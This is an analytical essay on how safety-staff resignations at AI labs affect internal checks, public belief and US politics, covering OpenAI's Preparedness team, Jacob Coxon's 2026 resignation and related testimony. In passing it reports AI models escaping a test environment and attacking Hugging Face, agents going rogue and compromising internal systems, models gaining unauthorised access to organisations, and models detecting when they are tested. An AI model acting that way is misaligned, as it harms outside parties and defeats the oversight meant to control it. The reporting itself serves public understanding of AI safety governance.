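Preparedness matters most here because it was an internal check whose purpose was to work out whether a model posed a catastrophic risk. Its leadership changed several times. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to work on AI reasoning in 2024, days before US senators wrote to Altman about safety. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily operations, and then also stepped down, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In February 2026 the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run the team.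 Its procedures stayed in place through each change of head, which suggests that a written role can continue after the person who fills it leaves.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Financial Times didn't withdraw its story. Both sides agree that different people now handle each hazard, but they disagree about whether this still counts as a team. Scandinaro stayed to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, and nobody appears to have lost a job.

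The Next Web's concern is that no single team now has an overall view. That could matter if a model is fairly good at both hacking and biology but reaches the danger threshold in neither. Each specialist could correctly report that the model had passed, but someone using both abilities could do more harm than either report suggested. Only Jain and the executives above her would be able to notice this, and Jain also runs the rest of safety systems.

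### Whether influence goes before people do

Most of the damage to OpenAI's Superalignment team came before its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned in May 2024, so a list of resignations would date the team's collapse too late. Executives had already been refusing its requests for compute for months. The team had lost Sutskever's advocacy and his seat on the board in November 2023, while he was still formally an employee. It mainly had its technical knowledge left, and most of that stayed at OpenAI with the 25 people the company reassigned. The earlier damage probably helped cause Leike's resignation.

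Accounts from other teams fit this order. Daniel Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI was increasingly marginalising people focused on AGI safety, and described a chilling effect on publishing research about the risks. Heidecke left after the safety teams were reorganised. People who quit have some reason to say their employer had stopped listening, since it explains why they stopped arguing. But as far as Kahn reported, his other sources had no resignation to justify, and five of them supported Leike's account of the compute.

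Leaving still did further damage. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team within days of Leike's resignation, and its AGI Readiness team when Brundage resigned. Executives may already have wanted to break up both teams, but if so, the leaders' presence had at least delayed them. In this pattern, a loss of influence leads to a resignation, which leads to a further loss of influence and sometimes, as in Campbell's case, to more resignations.

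In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, an essay written the week after Superalignment ended, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) argued that people who believed AI was dangerous would leave OpenAI only if it had clearly abandoned safety work. He thought OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world for them to work, because it had the strongest models, great resources and a good vantage point for sounding an alarm. He considered whether Superalignment had become obsolete and its two leaders were trying to stay relevant, but found this implausible because both could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable.

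His answer to that objection is convincing, but the step before it is weaker. Leike went to Anthropic, another leading lab, where he could do similar research. He could have moved because he expected better support there, even if OpenAI still took safety fairly seriously. Leike's exit is good evidence that his own team had lost the argument over resources, but weaker evidence about the people who test models before release. They worked under different managers, and the company needed their results for every launch.

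### Evidence from other employers

No published study measures what happens to an AI lab's internal checks when safety staff leave, so the nearest evidence comes from ordinary companies and banks. *Meta-Analytic Review of Employee Turnover as a Predictor of Firm Performance* (Hancock, Allen and colleagues, 2013) pooled 48 samples of organisations and found an average correlation of −0.03 between turnover and performance. That accounts for less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the variation in performance, although the link was stronger in some settings. *Turnover Rates and Organizational Performance* (Park and Shaw, 2013) pooled 110 samples and found a correlation near zero for dismissals and −0.15 for voluntary departures, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation.

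On these figures, most organisations cope well with people leaving. But the studies mostly measured outcomes such as sales, productivity and profit, which could all improve at a lab after its evaluators left if models then reached customers sooner. They also used overall turnover rates, which count losing a head of safety the same as losing a new recruit. The studies give reason not to assume that every resignation does harm, but they provide almost no evidence about a check whose failure shows up only in a rare disaster.

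Research on how quitting spreads among colleagues bears more directly on small safety teams. *Turnover Contagion* (Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) studied 45 branches of a regional bank and 1,038 departments of a national hospitality company. Employees were more likely to go on to quit when their colleagues were job-hunting and had weaker work and personal ties holding them in their jobs, even after allowing for the employees' own circumstances. One explanation is that watching colleagues look elsewhere makes leaving seem normal.

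At a lab, this would mean that safety staff can start influencing one another to leave before anyone resigns. However, contagion is hard to distinguish from a shared cause. Bank tellers with the same bad manager may all look for jobs without influencing one another, as may safety researchers who have all just lost an argument over compute. Kokotajlo's and Campbell's accounts of why people left OpenAI in 2024 suggest that both contagion and shared causes played a part.

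Risk management at banks is the closest match to a lab's internal checks, because risk managers are paid to restrain colleagues who make money. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored about 70 large American banking groups on the standing of their risk function. The criteria included whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive, whether they were among the best paid, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns during the crisis. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with less exposure to extreme losses in the next.

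A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid reckless loans, in which case the officer's standing partly reflects the bank's existing caution. Banks also bear many of their own losses and answer to regulators who can back a risk manager's judgement, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders. Even so, the study suggests that the standing of safety staff is a better measure than the number who leave. If a lab replaces its head of safety the same day but moves the job down a level, its headcount stays the same, but it would score lower on an index like the study's.

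### The case that a lab loses little

OpenAI's conduct after the departures of 2026 is the best evidence against the view that internal checks weaken when safety staff leave. Weeks before the reported end of the Preparedness team, the company had learned that models it was evaluating had escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open-source AI. OpenAI then paused training for two weeks and announced new security protocols (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). In early August it slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a level the company called critical. The News International reported that by October OpenAI had cancelled its latest model over safety problems found in testing, stopped training its most advanced models and warned more than 100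 institutions about rogue agents.

Those are costly decisions, and OpenAI made them after losing its head of safety systems and several other senior safety staff. Somebody was still testing models, reporting bad results and persuading executives to act. The pause in training is the weakest evidence of this, since almost any company would do something after such a public failure. The August slowdown is stronger evidence, because it followed from a threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. People who have since left helped write such policies, and in that sense a check can keep working after its designers have gone. OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision, so nobody outside can tell whether it came from a procedure or from a few stubborn individuals.

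The attack on Hugging Face also counts against the idea that a full set of safety teams would have prevented the worst failures. The Next Web reported that the breakout ran for months before anyone caught it, and for most of that time Heidecke was in his post and Preparedness was a named team with a head. Earlier departures may already have weakened those teams, but nobody has produced evidence that someone who left would have spotted the breakout.

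Some people think that breaking up a central safety team can be an improvement. Holmes argued in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* (2024) that moving Superalignment's researchers into the wider research arm could have advantages, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical. The Next Web made a similar case about Preparedness. Colleagues may send warnings to a central team and then forget about them, while specialists who sit with the engineers can see a problem as it develops. Many companies have placed their computer security specialists within engineering teams. But a specialist inside a product team may work for a manager who wants to ship the product. Which arrangement is safer probably depends on whether the specialist can take concerns to someone above that manager.

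Successors can also be as strict as the people they replace. Scandinaro came from a lab founded on concern about safety, and Jain had led safety teams before taking over from Heidecke. And a team that executives ignore may protect very little. By the spring of 2024, the Superalignment team was famous, but OpenAI had not given it the compute it had publicly promised. Some research was lost when the team was disbanded, but the move may also have corrected the false impression that a fifth of OpenAI's computing power was going to the problem.

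Robinson argued that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error and strengthens its safeguards afterwards, which guarantees periodic failures that grow as the models become more capable. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reported that he blamed a fast-paced culture for increasing the risk. He wants labs to use overlapping safeguards, as nuclear plants and busy airports do, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. A lab with such safeguards would also lose less when any one person resigned. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

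Outside assessments give mixed evidence on whether a lab's safety practices decline after a wave of departures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade the labs' safety practices. OpenAI's grade rose after its losses of 2024, from a D+ in December 2024 to a C in July 2025 and a C+ that December. But the institute changed its criteria between editions, and its panel relies heavily on what labs publish or disclose. A lab can improve its documents while giving its evaluators less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing of new models from months to days.

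Even that cut can't be attributed to departures. In the memo that WIRED saw, Mark Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and that release cycles had "come down greatly in turn". A lab under that pressure might shorten its tests even if every evaluator had stayed. None of these assessments separates the effect of departures from the effects of competition, growth and faster releases. Only the labs have the records for a better test, which would compare how many days a team had to test each model, and how often it delayed one, before and after a member left for an unrelated reason such as illness or a family move.

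## What outsiders learn from a resignation

People outside a lab can't see how long its evaluators had to test a model or how often executives overruled them. They do occasionally see a researcher resign and announce that the company is being reckless. Some readers treat the announcement as proof, and others as one employee's grievance. How much it should change anyone's mind depends on how often researchers would resign like this from a careful lab.

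### The arithmetic of a resignation

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts numbers on this. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In an invented example, an outsider thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a lab's safety practice is seriously deficient, which gives odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Then a researcher resigns in public. If a public resignation is twice as likely at a deficient lab as at a sound one, the likelihood ratio is 2, and the odds double to 0.86, a probability of 46 per cent. If it is six times as likely, the odds rise to 2.57 and the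 probability to 72 per cent.

A reader whose initial estimate was 5 per cent would raise it to about 10 per cent in the first case and 24 per cent in the second. Two people can therefore read the same resignation letter, reason correctly and still disagree about the lab.

What outsiders can learn from a resignation depends heavily on the lab's size. Suppose a sound lab has 300 staff, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of resigning and publicly denouncing it in any given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.995^300, or about 78 per cent. The result is the same for 3,000 staff with a 0.05 per cent chance each. A careful lab that hires many people who fear AI should therefore expect a public denunciation in most years.

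Suppose each employee at a deficient lab has a 1 per cent chance of resigning loudly, twice the chance at a sound lab. With 300 staff, the probability of at least one loud resignation is 95 per cent at the deficient lab and 78 per cent at the sound one. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so a loud resignation raises the outsider's probability that the lab is deficient from 30 per cent to 34. In a team of ten with the same individual rates, the ratio would be almost two and the probability would rise to 46 per cent, because a sound team that small rarely produces a loud resignation.

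For a large lab, an outsider learns more from the number of loud resignations in a year than from the bare fact that one happened:

| Loud resignations in a year | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the lab is deficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.44 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.89 | 28% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 43% |
| 4 | 3.6 | 61% |
| 5 | 7.2 | 76% |

At these rates, a year with only one loud resignation should reassure an outsider, because a deficient lab would average three a year and a sound one 1.5. The table also assumes that staff decide independently. If five friends resign over the same meeting, their departures may provide little more evidence than one. A year without loud resignations is reassuring only if staff are free to speak, since a lab whose contracts forbid criticism could have none no matter how bad its practice was.

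### Why some resignations are better evidence

A resignation is usually better evidence of bad practice when the leaver gives up a lot, because the sacrifice deters people with mild doubts. In another invented example, 2 per cent of staff at a deficient lab and 1 per cent at a sound one would resign loudly if they lost nothing by it. If it cost them a year's pay, only the deeply worried would still do it, and the figures might fall to 0.6 and 0.1 per cent, raising the ratio from two to six. This works only if deep worry is more common where practice is bad. Sacrifice screens out insincerity much better than error, since people can give up a great deal for a mistaken belief. An outsider should also subtract whatever the leaver gains, such as fame or a career in advocacy.

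Specific claims help because outsiders can check them, so careless or dishonest critics have a reason to avoid making them. Kahn, for example, checked Jan Leike's complaint about compute with other people who knew the Superalignment team's work.

Two researchers who resigned in the same week of February 2026 differed on this point. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, posted his farewell letter on 9 February. According to NE Herald's *World in peril* (2026), he wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises" as well as from AI. Commentators guessed that he had left because of compromises on safety, but the letter contained little they could use to check this.

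Two days later Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, explained in the New York Times that she had quit over its decision to test advertisements in ChatGPT. Outsiders already knew about the advertisements, but her essay gave them an insider's judgement of where they would lead. Hitzig had worked on how OpenAI built and priced its models, and she feared the company would come under pressure to exploit what users had confided to the chatbot.

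To be good evidence about a lab's safety testing, a resignation also has to come from someone in a position to know about it. David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's safety reports, saw the company's testing first-hand. An engineer on another team might know about it only from gossip, and could be about as likely to quit over gossip at a lab with sound testing as at one with deficient testing. That engineer's resignation would then be hardly any evidence about the testing.

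Agreement from others strengthens the evidence if they have their own reasons. Two independent resignations, each with a likelihood ratio of two, combine to a ratio of four, which raises the invented 30 per cent to 63. If the second person quit only because of the first one's letter, their resignation adds almost nothing. Colleagues who stay and agree in public can be useful witnesses, since they have their own access and risk annoying an employer they still depend on.

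### Directors and officials who resigned

Nobody has measured how well resignations from AI labs predict later trouble. The closest research concerns company directors. In *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017), Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz studied firms that had unexpectedly lost an independent director, a board member with no job in the firm's management. Afterwards these firms performed worse and made worse acquisitions. They were also more likely to restate their earnings, be sued by shareholders and suffer an extreme fall in share price. Share prices fell when the departures became public, so investors seem to have expected trouble.

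Directors who leave a firm before it runs into trouble may have seen the trouble coming, or their departure may have caused it by depriving the firm of a good overseer. To test this, Fahlenbrach and colleagues looked at directors who had died, since a death removes an overseer for reasons unrelated to the firm's prospects. Their results better fitted the first explanation. The departures therefore gave outsiders a useful warning, but they also meant that someone who understood the problem was no longer on the board when it arrived.

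A lab researcher's resignation is probably weaker evidence than a director's. A board might have ten members, all of whom see the accounts and would rather leave before a scandal breaks, whereas a lab has hundreds or thousands of researchers, most of whom see one part of the work. The study also relied on bad events that become public within a few years, such as restated earnings. Poor safety practice at a lab might produce no visible event for a long time, so it would be hard to build a similar record.

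*Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010) covers the narrower case of outside directors who announced their resignations publicly, some of whom criticised the firm as they left. These announcements are closer to a researcher's post on social media. Like any list of public resignations from labs, the study leaves out people who fell out with management and left quietly. American securities rules partly close this gap for directors. A listed company must disclose that a director has resigned over a disagreement, and must file any letter the director writes about it. No such rule covers a lab's researchers, so outsiders hear only from those who choose to speak.

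In *Resignation in Protest* (1975), Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck counted 389 resignations from top US federal posts between 1900 and 1970, of which only 34, about 9 per cent, came with a public protest. Many of the other 355 officials presumably had no quarrel with the government. But Weisband and Franck argued that loyalty to the team also kept officials who did disagree from saying so, so a quiet departure is poor evidence that an official was content. AI researchers protest more readily, so outsiders should infer less from one researcher's protest than they would have from a cabinet secretary's in 1960.

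### Jacob Coxon's resignation, September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic is the most widely read from an AI lab so far. Coxon, who was 27, announced it on X, almost certainly on the evening of Tuesday 8 September in the United States. *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) gives "late Tuesday", and the Associated Press also reported Tuesday. The Turkish site Harici (2026) dated the post 9 September, as it was already Wednesday in Turkey. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dated it Monday 7 September.

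Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) wrongly calls him a former safety researcher. The mistake matters because readers would expect a safety researcher to know which tests a lab had skipped. Coxon's job let him see closely how quickly the models were improving, but not necessarily how Anthropic tested them before release. Raising objections wasn't part of his job, though, so his warning was harder to discount than a safety team's.

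He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He said staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the stakes but were caught in the race, believing that any rival who got there first would be less careful. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* adds that he didn't call either company's safety work fake. He thought it was inadequate given the pressure on it, and that private companies shouldn't be making such a decision alone.

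The next day he told a reporter that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. But he said he worried that in the future, a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners or skip steps in its oversight. He quit because of that pressure and the growing difficulty of monitoring models that can detect when someone is testing them.

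That interview changes what his resignation is evidence for. He declined to say whether Anthropic's current practice is seriously deficient. After three years at two of the leading labs, he did strongly believe that competition will push careful people into carelessness. This broader claim may well be more important, but outsiders had already heard it many times.

Coxon gave up all his Anthropic shares by leaving after four months, because they begin to vest only after six. Nolan reported that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly within weeks, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Axios pointed out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had mostly done so after years of work, presumably with their shares already vested, though Daniel Kokotajlo had put his OpenAI shares at risk. Coxon still held shares in OpenAI, so his criticism of that company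 went against his own financial interest. He also said he was leaving the industry, so a better offer from a rival is an unlikely motive.

### Agreement from colleagues who stayed

Public support from people still at Anthropic set this resignation apart from earlier ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that Coxon was correct and that staff really do believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's cognitive oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more worried. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called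 Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

These employees are good witnesses to some of what Coxon wrote. They know the research, and they spoke against only their employer's interests, while the company was preparing its share sale. But they confirmed only that insiders think the danger is real and that the technical problem is unsolved. Hubinger came close to disagreeing with the claim that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, since he also wrote that he believed the company was trying its best.

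The belief they confirmed was also already fairly well known. Nolan noted that in a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10 per cent when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI. People who already knew that survey had little reason to revise their view of what researchers think, while those who had assumed the talk of extinction was a sales pitch had much more.

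Hubinger's remark about having no plan is probably the most informative statement in the episode, because it describes a specific situation at a named company and Hubinger leads the relevant research. He might never have said it so plainly if a colleague hadn't just resigned.

### Two objections to the warning

Journalists soon complained that Coxon had named no specific failings. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, wrote that he had not identified a dangerous project that a regulator could stop, or a time when leaders had ignored a warning. She quoted Taylor Lorenz, a technology journalist, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and predicted that this would lead to terrible policy. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News observed that Coxon had revealed nothing that wasn't already public, so he was not blowing the whistle on either company.

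Krietzberg's description is accurate, but Coxon never claimed otherwise. His complaint was about the race itself, which no leaked email would prove. Evidence of things going wrong was also already public. OpenAI had admitted to the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Outsiders could already learn about those failures without Coxon, but they could use his opinion on whether the companies were likely to prevent the next ones.

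Forlini also gave him some credit for forfeiting his shares, and suggested that a warning without details might make it easier for other researchers to speak, since they would no longer feel that they had to prove a case first. That could be right, but if people can easily speak out without giving details, more people at sound labs will do it too, and each new warning will be weaker evidence of a problem.

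The critics are right that the post was weak evidence of misconduct. Their argument about the harm it could do is less convincing, because a vague warning leads to terrible policy only if lawmakers act on fear without checking the facts. Several of the lawmakers who responded began by sending OpenAI detailed questions.

Lichtenberg raised a different objection, that attention can spread regardless of evidence. He drew on the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so others hear it more often. In a related process, an information cascade, people reasonably set aside their own doubts about a belief because many others have endorsed it. Something as trivial as the timing of a post can start either one.

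A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, as Lichtenberg acknowledged. A post could reach 100 million views whether the lab it describes is deficient or sound, depending on the week and on who shared it, so the number of views has a likelihood ratio of about one. The size of the audience is therefore no reason to believe Coxon more or less than Sharma.

### From attention to belief

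Commentary on the resignation often conflated attention, belief and policy change, which are separate effects. The effect on attention is the easiest to establish. Lichtenberg reported that Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's in 2024 and about 1 million for Sharma's. But the figure for Sharma covers only the first 48 hours. *The World Is In Peril* (Rubacek, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times, which is not the most reliable source, put his eventual total at more than 14 million. If that is right, Coxon's lead over Sharma was closer to tenfold than a hundredfold. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) said that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but view counts overstate the number of readers because one person can account for several views.

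Still, the warning reached people who don't follow AI. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her followers on Instagram to take it seriously, and an arts reporter in Forlini's group chat asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

Timing probably explains much of this, since more senior people had given similar warnings before. When Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, ChatGPT was five months old and there was little public hostility to AI to amplify his warning. Lichtenberg reported that American opinion turned against new data centres in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 77 per cent of respondents to one poll were worried about electricity prices, and at least 71 per cent in other polls opposed a data centre in their own area. Forlini gave more weight to the Hugging Face attack, which gave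 the public a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

Other insiders besides Coxon spoke up that week. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had warned the day before that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reported that a few hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast.

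It is much harder to show that the resignation changed what people believed. Americans were worried about AI afterwards. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported the poll result in its title on 2 October, and six days later AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who thought so at 64 per cent. But neither figure has a comparable one from early September, so Americans may have been just as worried the week before Coxon resigned.

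YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that this concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but stayed almost level among conservatives, at 45 and then 44 per cent. The rise among liberals could have had many causes over three years. Still, the difference between the groups suggests that warnings about this risk don't persuade everyone equally, since conservatives heard them too.

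A poll that happened to be running that week could provide better evidence. The people interviewed on the Monday and on the Thursday would have been similar, so a jump in concern between the two groups would be a decent sign of an effect. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of Coxon's remarks from that of Pachocki's and Clark's.

### What changed in politics

Politicians responded within about two days. Rozen (2026) wrote in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that Coxon's resignation had increased alarm about AI. In a Reuters report from the week of the post, Rozen described the response as broader than after earlier staff warnings and said it included lawmakers who rarely joined debates on AI. Democrats led the response, among them Patty Murray, Chris Murphy and Mark Kelly, who wrote that "Washington needs to wake up". Fewer Republicans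 took part, but one, Anna Paulina Luna, called for a special House session on AI. In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for an international treaty on superintelligence, according to Lichtenberg.

It is fair to attribute most of these statements to the resignation, because the politicians made them in response to it. Proposals for legislation are another matter, since several had begun earlier:

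- **The ban on superintelligence.** Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon posted, as Euronews (2026) reported. The resignation can't have caused it.
- **The bipartisan Senate bill.** Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were working on a bill about catastrophic risks. Thune had told Reuters in late July that he had been at it "for quite a while".
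- **The inquiries into OpenAI.** Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal each wrote to the company on or about the day after the post, but they asked about rogue agents, and other lawmakers had been sending similar letters for weeks.
- **OpenAI's call for mandatory national safety rules.** The company published it on 9 September and cited its own models and research. The resignation may have affected the timing.

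A resignation can easily get too much credit, as it did for the Senate bill. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, wrote that Coxon's warning had "jolted awake" some lawmakers and that the senators might introduce their bill, which was already in the works, as early as the following week. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, summarised Gold's article and said that the resignation had largely motivated the bill. Gold had not written that, and Thune's remark in July rules it out, so at most the resignation made the senators move faster on the bill.

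If it did, the effect was short-lived. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 29 September the talks had stalled and there would be no committee action before the November election. Cruz said the two parties did not yet agree on the text. In December, lawmakers were still discussing what the next Congress might do about the bills before it, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

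Campaigners found the warning useful. The lobby group Americans for Responsible Innovation and many other organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September asking for binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" as reasons to act. The incidents were evidence of a failure, and the former staff were willing to say that it was part of a pattern. Either might have achieved less alone. Hinton, Leike and Sharma had all given warnings without a recent public failure to point to, and none drew a comparable response from Congress.

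The resignation drew attention and prompted a burst of political statements. It may have changed some beliefs, and it probably brought forward work already under way. Three months later, it had not led to any federal law.

### Former staff as witnesses

Some former staff later testified, which lets legislators ask follow-up questions, as they usually can't with a post on X. Kokotajlo appeared on 30 September before the Senate subcommittee that Hawley chairs. In his published opening remarks, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said he had left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence in it and partly to speak more freely.

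Kokotajlo told the senators that several groups of agents had gone rogue, and that at least one had seriously compromised OpenAI's internal systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had been able to investigate only one of the incidents, with six days on the company's premises. Kokotajlo called for the labs to be far more open and to use much less of their computing power for automating AI research, perhaps 10 per cent instead of the half or so that recent estimates suggest.

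But he had left OpenAI more than two years before the incidents he was describing, so on those the senators were hearing the judgement of an informed outsider, a forecaster who knew the company's habits. He quoted Dan Selsam, a researcher still at OpenAI, for a view from inside. Selsam had written that he barely looks at raw code any more. After a while, a current employee who is willing to speak is a better source than a former one.

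This hearing is only weakly linked to Coxon, because Hawley had opened his inquiry to examine the attack on Hugging Face. Coxon's own testimony followed more directly from his resignation. On 5 October he appeared voluntarily before the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills. *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that all 51 members were called to the hearing, the first of its kind since 2022.

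Coxon repeated that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, but gave more detail than he had in September. He said that by the end of his time at Anthropic he had been trying to automate his own job. He also said that AI now wrote most of the code at such companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". An auditor could test that claim by measuring how much of a lab's code people review before the lab uses it, and how thoroughly.

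Kokotajlo and Alex Turner also testified in New York under subpoena. Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June over a contract with the Pentagon, gave the most detailed account of the three. He said he had sent Demis Hassabis, then the lab's chief executive, 25 pages of proposed contract terms and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, who by Turner's account had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. Turner's complaint was about military use, not about losing control of a model, but he gave names, a document and a sequence of events, each of which Google could confirm or deny. Coxon's critics had wanted Coxon to provide details that could be checked in this way.

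## How staff who stay exert influence

For voice to work, staff usually have to notice a problem, judge that speaking up is safe and useful, reach someone with power, and get a decision changed. Alex Turner did the first three when trying to change Google's Pentagon contract, but did not get it changed.

### From noticing a problem to changing a decision

Each step depends on the one before, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. A lab whose staff speak up freely can therefore still correct few of its mistakes. In a hypothetical lab, staff notice 60 per cent of the serious faults in its safeguards, raise half of those, get half of the ones they raise to an executive, and change the decision in 40 per cent of the cases that reach one. They correct 6 per cent of the faults. Even if they raised every fault they noticed, they would correct only 12 per cent.

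People usually have to be close to the work to notice a fault in it, and AI now does much of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists several ways this could weaken oversight. Researchers could lose the detailed knowledge of systems and code that they need to find errors. The AI's mistakes may be harder to spot, and faster progress leaves less time to look for them.

Someone who notices a fault may be afraid to mention it. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 wrote to its safety committees that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. People also keep quiet because they have already given up on the lab.

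*Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) measured how much 499 managers in the restaurant industry spoke up to their superiors about possible improvements. It compared this with their intention to leave and their emotional commitment to the company, which is close to what Hirschman meant by loyalty. Managers who intended to leave spoke up less, but committed managers were no more likely to speak up than others. Intention to leave also helped to explain why managers with abusive bosses, or poor relations with their bosses, spoke up less.

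The result fits poorly with Hirschman's expectation that loyalty would encourage voice. It also seems inconsistent with the survey by Rusbult and colleagues, in which staff with good alternatives reported more voice. Both findings could hold if people speak up more when they are able to leave but less once they have decided to. In that case, a safety researcher who gives up on a lab in March and resigns in September may hold the post for six months without being much of a check on the lab. The direction of cause is uncertain, though, because managers whose suggestions had no effect might both stop making them and start planning to leave.

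Colleagues can sometimes see this withdrawal. In *Pre-Quitting Behaviors*, Gardner, Van Iddekinge and Hom asked people who had quit and their managers what leavers do before they go. The measure they built from the answers improved on established predictors of who would quit. A lab's managers could therefore notice signs of a critic's departure before the critic announces it.

Staff who speak up must also reach someone who can act. Detert et al. (2013) distinguished voice directed at colleagues, at one's own boss and at leaders elsewhere in the organisation. They argued that speaking to another unit's manager may improve that unit, or the whole organisation, without particularly benefiting the speaker's own unit. If an engineer reports a weakness in another team's safeguards, everyone gains from the fix, but the engineer's manager may see only lost time.

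Status helps people get heard, but warning of problems may not earn it. *The Social Consequences of Voice* reports a three-wave field study and an experiment in which people who proposed improvements gained status and were more likely to emerge as leaders, with men gaining the most. People who warned of problems did not see these gains. Much of a safety team's job is to warn of problems, so its members could speak up often and well for years without gaining the status that would make executives listen.

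Whether a warning changes anything depends heavily on the manager who receives it. *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?* (McClean, Burris and Detert, 2013) used data collected over two periods from 136 restaurants to compare each restaurant's level of employee voice with its staff turnover. It also measured how open the management team was to change, how far the manager took part in decisions, and how much access the manager had to the organisation's resources. Restaurants with more voice had higher turnover where any one of these was low, and lower turnover where it was high.

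*Voice More and Stay Longer* summarises earlier research as suggesting that employees who can air their concerns are less likely to quit. McClean and colleagues' results add that the listener must be able to act on those concerns. Bad management might explain why restaurants with more complaints also had more departures, but it alone wouldn't explain why that relationship reversed under stronger managers.

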